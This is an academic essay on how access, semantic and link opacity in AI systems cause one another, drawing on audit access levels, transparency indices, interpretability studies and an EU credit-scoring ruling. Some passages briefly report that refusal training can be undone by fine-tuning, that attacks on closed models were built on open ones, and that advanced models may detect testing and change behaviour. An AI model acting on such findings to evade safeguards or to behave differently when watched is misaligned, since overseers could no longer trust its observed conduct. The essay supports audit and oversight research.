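In the earlier example of a closed system that discovers the law of gravitation, X is the condition that the system expresses the law only in the part the physicist cannot interpret. If the system prints the law in a code she cannot read, both S and X hold, but if only its internal numbers are meaningless to her, S holds without X. Y includes cases like the pneumonia model, which doctors can read but which contains no information about treatment.

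On this account, Facchini and Termine's "whenever" applies to S and X together, and only S by itself has to be insufficient for link opacity. But this doesn't quite remove the contradiction, because opacity is relative to a purpose. If a person only wants to understand a phenomenon, the levels that matter for her purpose are those that matter for understanding it. Semantic opacity for that purpose would then already include X, so it would be sufficient for link opacity.

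The hospital score with published weights, coded variables and causal evidence shows how to avoid this. Its formula is relevant to understanding falls, but the clinician cannot say what V1 stands for. She still learns what causes falls from the sentence on the screen. A relevant level can therefore be uninterpretable while another part of the system provides the same information. Facchini and Termine's statement is true only if "relevant" means that the person cannot get the information elsewhere in the system. It is then compatible with their claim of independence.

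The same analysis works for all three influences:

| Influence | What else has to be true | Another way the effect can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Access opacity causes semantic opacity | Nobody tells the person what the inaccessible part means. | The developer publishes the model but replaces the variables' names with codes. |
| Access opacity causes link opacity | The inaccessible part contains information about the phenomenon that the outputs do not convey. | The training data do not show what causes what. |
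| Semantic opacity causes link opacity | No part that the person can interpret conveys the same information. | The training data do not show what causes what. |

Facchini and Termine say they list only some of the influences, and at least one runs in the opposite direction. Suppose an auditor has to find out whether a published credit model uses applicants' sex. She can look up the weight for sex if the columns have names. If they are labelled V1 to V40, she can still trace every calculation, but she can't tell which weight to check. Not knowing what the columns mean has limited her access, at least for this purpose.

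### When neither form causes the other

Mackie himself discussed a well-known weakness in his account. When factory hooters sound in Manchester at five o'clock, workers in London go home. The hooters can meet the definition of an INUS condition for the London workers' leaving, but they don't cause it, because both events happen as a result of it being five o'clock.

Access and semantic opacity also have shared causes, such as a system's complexity or a person's lack of background knowledge. A loan officer who has never studied statistics may be unable to follow a regression model's calculations or say what its coefficients mean. Neither problem has to cause the other, and a course in statistics might solve both.

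Suppose that size is the only thing that connects the two forms in a group of 200 systems. Each form affects 90 per cent of the large systems and 10 per cent of the small ones, and among systems of the same size the two are unrelated:

| | Both forms | Access only | Semantic only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 large systems | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 100 small systems | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| All 200 systems | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

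Of the 100 access-opaque systems, 82 are also semantically opaque, compared with 18 of the other 100. System size explains this difference, so it does not show that access opacity causes semantic opacity. Whether or not people have access, 90 per cent of the large systems and 10 per cent of the small ones are semantically opaque. Giving people access to a large system would not help them interpret it.

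Testing whether access matters requires changing it while keeping the system and its users the same. Auditing comes close to such a test, because companies can give auditors different levels of access to the same model.

### What auditors can do with more access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) compare what outside auditors can do with different kinds of access. They use "access" to mean what a company makes available, not knowledge of what each element does.

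| Kind of access | What auditors get | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | They can enter inputs and see the outputs. | Run standard tests and search for inputs that make the system fail |
| Grey-box | They also see some internal information, such as the probabilities of different outputs. | Use this information to guide the search |
| White-box | They can see all weights and activations, calculate how small changes affect the result, and train the model further. | Find failures more efficiently, study internal mechanisms and look for hidden abilities |
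| Outside-the-box | They receive code, documentation, training data or the results of internal tests. | Trace problems to the data or to developers' decisions |

Some of these differences concern meaning. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers when users mention that they are conservative or liberal. With black-box access, she can only collect answers and look for a pattern, and she may miss the questions that would reveal one. With white-box access, she can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activations. If no classifier can do this, the model probably has no such information to act on.

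This is better evidence than a list of harmless answers, but it is not proof, because the classifier may be too weak to find information that is there. Finding the information would also be inconclusive, since a model may represent a user's politics without using that representation. Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect.

Further training can reveal what a model has learned but does not normally show. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, yet several studies that Casper and colleagues cite found that training on a small number of harmful examples could almost entirely undo this. An auditor who sees only the refusals might wrongly conclude that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge. Nor can the auditor make up for missing access by asking the model, because language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they made them.

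Casper and colleagues offer a survey and an argument, so they don't measure how much more a given auditor would find with white-box access. Some of their evidence suggests that auditors can work around a lack of access. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were secret, by developing them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones.

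*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Auditors can easily query a system many times, use the same methods whatever is inside it, and see how it would actually behave. Black-box access also avoids some of the risks of stronger access, such as leaks. These are good reasons to test outputs when the question is about behaviour. An auditor may not need the weights to find out whether a lender rejects more women than men, but probably does need them to find out what the model has learned about women.

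Access to the weights is therefore a good candidate for an INUS condition. It doesn't guarantee a single interpretation, since even the tiny XOR network had thousands. It also isn't always necessary, because someone who already knows what a model means can explain it to people who lack access. But researchers who want to interpret a network's internal states themselves have to be able to examine them.

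### How much companies disclose

Outsiders' access to the largest models depends mostly on what companies choose to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes) on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the wages they pay people to prepare data.

| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
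| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same indicators as the first edition but covered more companies. The 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable, although *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes the fall between them as a deterioration. According to Stanford CRFM's page on *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers added indicators, made several others stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI. A company that published the same information as a year earlier could therefore have received a lower score.

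The Index measures disclosure, so it mainly covers one cause of access opacity. A company could score well and still have a model that nobody can interpret, because publishing wages or energy use does not explain any of the model's parameters. In the 2025 results, companies disclosed least about their training data and the computing power they used for training. Without the data, outsiders can't check whether a model learned from a biased sample, which they often need to know before trusting what it suggests about the world.

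### Secrecy behind complexity

Secrecy and complexity both cause access opacity, but complexity can also make secrecy easier to maintain. If everyone believes nobody can understand a system, a company can refuse to disclose how it works without seeming to hide anything. Police officers, for example, have sometimes acted on an algorithm's predictions while saying they did not understand how it produced them.

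Cofone and Strandburg (2026) analyse this kind of behaviour in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*. A principal-agent problem arises when one party acts on behalf of another who cannot fully observe what it does, as when a client cannot tell how hard her lawyer is working. Here the agents are decision-makers who use algorithms and are supposed to serve the public interest. Cofone and Strandburg argue that these decision-makers may use opacity to hide bias, inefficiency or a failure to do their job.

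Their remedy begins with outcomes, which outsiders can observe without seeing the algorithm. If a system's decisions differ greatly between social groups, or if it makes one type of error far more often than another, they propose that the law should presume that the decision-maker must disclose more. The decision-maker could rebut this presumption. Suppose a lender wrongly rejects 20 per cent of reliable applicants in one district and 4 per cent in another. These figures don't show why the rates differ, and the reason may be innocent, but the lender would now have to give it. The lender could no longer end the discussion by saying that the system is too complex.

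Some writers hold that complexity can make secrecy harder to maintain. The programmers of a large conventional program usually understand it far better than outsiders do, because they wrote its rules. But nobody wrote the parameters of a neural network, and its developers can't read them either. What they know better than outsiders is how they collected the data and set up the training. These steps take much less code than a large conventional program. Outside auditors could examine them without understanding the finished network, and companies would find it harder to claim that the audit exposed valuable code.

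The argument is right that what companies don't know differs from what they don't disclose, but companies have a greater advantage over outsiders than it implies. Developers can examine activations, retrain the network and compare versions, while outsiders who see only outputs cannot. The Index suggests that companies are especially secretive about the training process. An audit of that process would reduce their advantage only if the law or a contract required them to cooperate.

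Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, distinguishes cases of opacity that disclosure would solve from cases that it would not. COMPAS, a secret program for predicting reoffending, is one that it would solve. Wisconsin's Supreme Court could not verify the program's method, but allowed judges to use it with written warnings about its limitations. Rost argues that anyone with statistical training could assess the method if the company disclosed it. At the other extreme are advanced models that recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Rost thinks that publishing their weights and training records would not be enough to show overseers how they behave when nobody is testing them.

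Rost compares six ways of governing AI and presents the pattern as a hypothesis, because a single analyst made all the ratings. The most capable systems in the comparison are also subject to some of the weakest rules, so the comparison can't show whether capability or weak rules make oversight difficult. The distinction between the extremes doesn't depend on those ratings, however, since disclosure helps only to the extent that secrecy was the obstacle.

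### From meaning to discovery

If semantic opacity can cause link opacity, then working out what a model's internal states mean should sometimes teach people about the world. Two recent projects, one on proteins and one on chess, support this.

Elana Simon and James Zou's InterPLM project studied ESM-2, a network that learns from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins. Individual units in such networks often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Simon and Zou therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each set of activations h as a weighted sum of features:

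h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, and each a measures how strongly that pattern is present. There are many more patterns than units in the original layer, but training keeps most a values at zero for any given input, so only a few of these patterns, or features, are active at once. Simon and Zou checked whether the features were active at places in proteins that biologists had already labelled, such as sites where other molecules attach. In a single layer, more than two thousand features matched known biological concepts, compared with a few dozen individual units.

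Most of this evidence is about what the features mean and not yet about biology. When a feature matches a known binding site, biologists learn what the feature stands for, but they already knew about the site. They can discover something new when a feature doesn't match the database. If it is active at a place that resembles known binding sites but has no label, the database may have left out a binding site. Biologists could not have read this hypothesis off the raw activations, and they still have to test it.

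Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for new ideas in AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. They searched its activations for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They discarded patterns that also occurred in human games and those that another network could not learn from examples. They then tested four leading grandmasters on positions that illustrated the remaining patterns, showed them AlphaZero's solutions to some of these, and tested them again on new positions. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the second test.

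The study compared only four players' results before and after, so practice may explain some of the improvement. If the effect is real, the grandmasters learned something about chess from a program whose calculations they could not follow. They learned from examples rather than definitions, so a person may be able to grasp a concept well enough to use it without being able to put it into words.

Chess is also an unusually favourable case because its rules are completely known and a player can test an idea by playing it. AlphaZero's training games were real games of chess, so what it learned about winning them was about chess itself. A protein network, by contrast, learns from evolved sequences, and a feature may reflect which organisms biologists have studied most instead of how proteins work. Interpreting the feature makes it easier to ask which of these it reflects, but answering that requires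 evidence from outside the network.

Both projects also provide some evidence that access opacity can cause link opacity, because researchers who could see only the networks' outputs, and not their activations, could not have found the same patterns. The hospital score shows this more directly, because the epidemiologist who knew about frailty could work out the effect of hourly checks only if she could find out their weight in the score.

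### When more transparency makes things worse

One form of opacity can cause another, but reducing the first can also make the second worse. Coding the columns of the public data set on card fraud gave outsiders access to real data but hid what the columns meant.

Showing people how a model works can also make them worse at using it. In experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The models were functionally identical, but some used two features and others eight, and only some participants could see how the model calculated its prediction. Participants who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at anticipating its predictions, but they did not follow them more closely. Participants who saw a model's workings were also less able to notice and correct its large mistakes,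 apparently because they had too much information.

Displaying the weights reduced access opacity for the purpose of anticipating the model's output, but it did not help people judge whether the output was right. To notice that a price is absurd, a person has to think about the apartment, and studying the weights may distract her from it. The participants were not property experts with years of experience of one model, so professionals might do better. But the results contradict the assumption that showing a model's workings can only help people judge it.

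*Update Opacity* distinguishes three reasons why users may not understand a change to an AI system. The relevant information may be unrecorded, inaccessible to users, or too long or too technical for them to use. Publishing every change gives users access to the information, but may give them even more material that they can't use.

Suppose a hospital's diagnostic system receives 40 updates in a month, of which three affect how doctors should interpret its results. If the hospital sends out all 40 notices and a doctor has time to read ten of them at random, the chance that she misses all three important ones is

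(30/40) × (29/39) × (28/38) ≈ 0.41,

or about 41 per cent. The chance that she reads all three is only about 1 per cent. If the hospital sent her eight notices that included these three, she could read everything that mattered.

*Update Opacity* proposes that developers record all changes but tell users only about those that cross certain thresholds, which would differ between groups of users. A small shift in accuracy for one group of patients might matter to their doctors but not to the hospital's accountants. The paper supports this proposal with argument rather than measurements of how users respond. Someone would still have to decide which changes matter, and a threshold set too high would hide changes that doctors need to know about. Auditors could check those decisions if they had access to the full record.

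### A formula that explains nothing

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether disclosing a formula counts as explaining a decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, referred to as CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy.

EU data protection law entitles people in CK's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed the rest was a trade secret. The information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment that had lost her the contract.

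An Austrian court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data led to the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check this information.

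The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough by itself. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it might be appropriate to tell people how far different data about them would have led to a different result.

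In Facchini and Termine's terms, disclosing the formula would have ended the secrecy but not necessarily the opacity. If CK could not follow the formula, she would still have lacked access to the relevant elements, because she would not have known what role they played in her case. If its factors had been internal codes, she also could not have said what the formula meant. The judgment rejects the idea that a company explains a decision simply by hiding nothing, although it doesn't use these categories and it interprets a law instead of measuring what people understand.

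The expert's request for the formula was still reasonable, because a short, clear explanation may be false, and CK had good reason to suspect that the first one was. Someone, though not necessarily CK, has to check the explanation against the calculation. When a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, the Court requires it to give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law may not impose a general ban on access to trade secrets. CK can thus receive an explanation she understands, while an official with the necessary expertise examines the calculation.

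CK wouldn't learn from either document why people fail to pay their phone bills. She might learn that she would have passed with a different address, but that is a fact about the score, and it doesn't follow that moving house would make her more likely to pay. This may not matter for contesting the decision, but an economist who wanted to understand debt would find the score link-opaque even after a perfect explanation.

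### Matching remedies to causes

The remedies for access, semantic and link opacity are roughly disclosure, interpretation and experiment, respectively. The match is inexact because each form of opacity has several causes, and a remedy addresses a particular cause. For instance, if a company has replaced its variable names with codes, it can remove the resulting semantic opacity by disclosing the names, without any interpretability research.

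| Form | Cause | Remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Secrecy | Disclosure to the public, an auditor or a court | The person may not be able to follow what she receives. |
| Access | Complexity or lack of skill | A simpler model, a selective explanation or training | A simpler account may leave out something that matters. |
| Semantic | The developer withholds names or definitions | Disclosure of what the variables stand for | Mixtures of variables may have no familiar meaning. |
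| Semantic | Nobody has an interpretation | Research on the model's internal states | Several interpretations may fit equally well. |
| Link | The informative part of the model is secret or uninterpreted | Disclosure or interpretation, followed by tests | The model may have learned a misleading pattern. |
| Link | The data do not show what causes what | Experiments, or causal assumptions that people can defend | The result may not apply in other circumstances. |

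A company can disclose a model to auditors without publishing it. Casper and colleagues describe arrangements in which auditors run their own analyses on a model without being able to copy its parameters, or work on the company's premises, which they compare with nuclear inspections. Such arrangements would reduce access opacity for the auditors, but customers would still depend on what the auditors were able and willing to tell them.

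An experiment can proceed even if the model stays closed. The hospital could test hourly checks by assigning them to patients at random, without seeing the score's weights. The clinician would learn from the trial whether the checks prevent falls, but the score based on past records would be as link-opaque as before unless its developers built the trial's result into the score or reported it on the screen.
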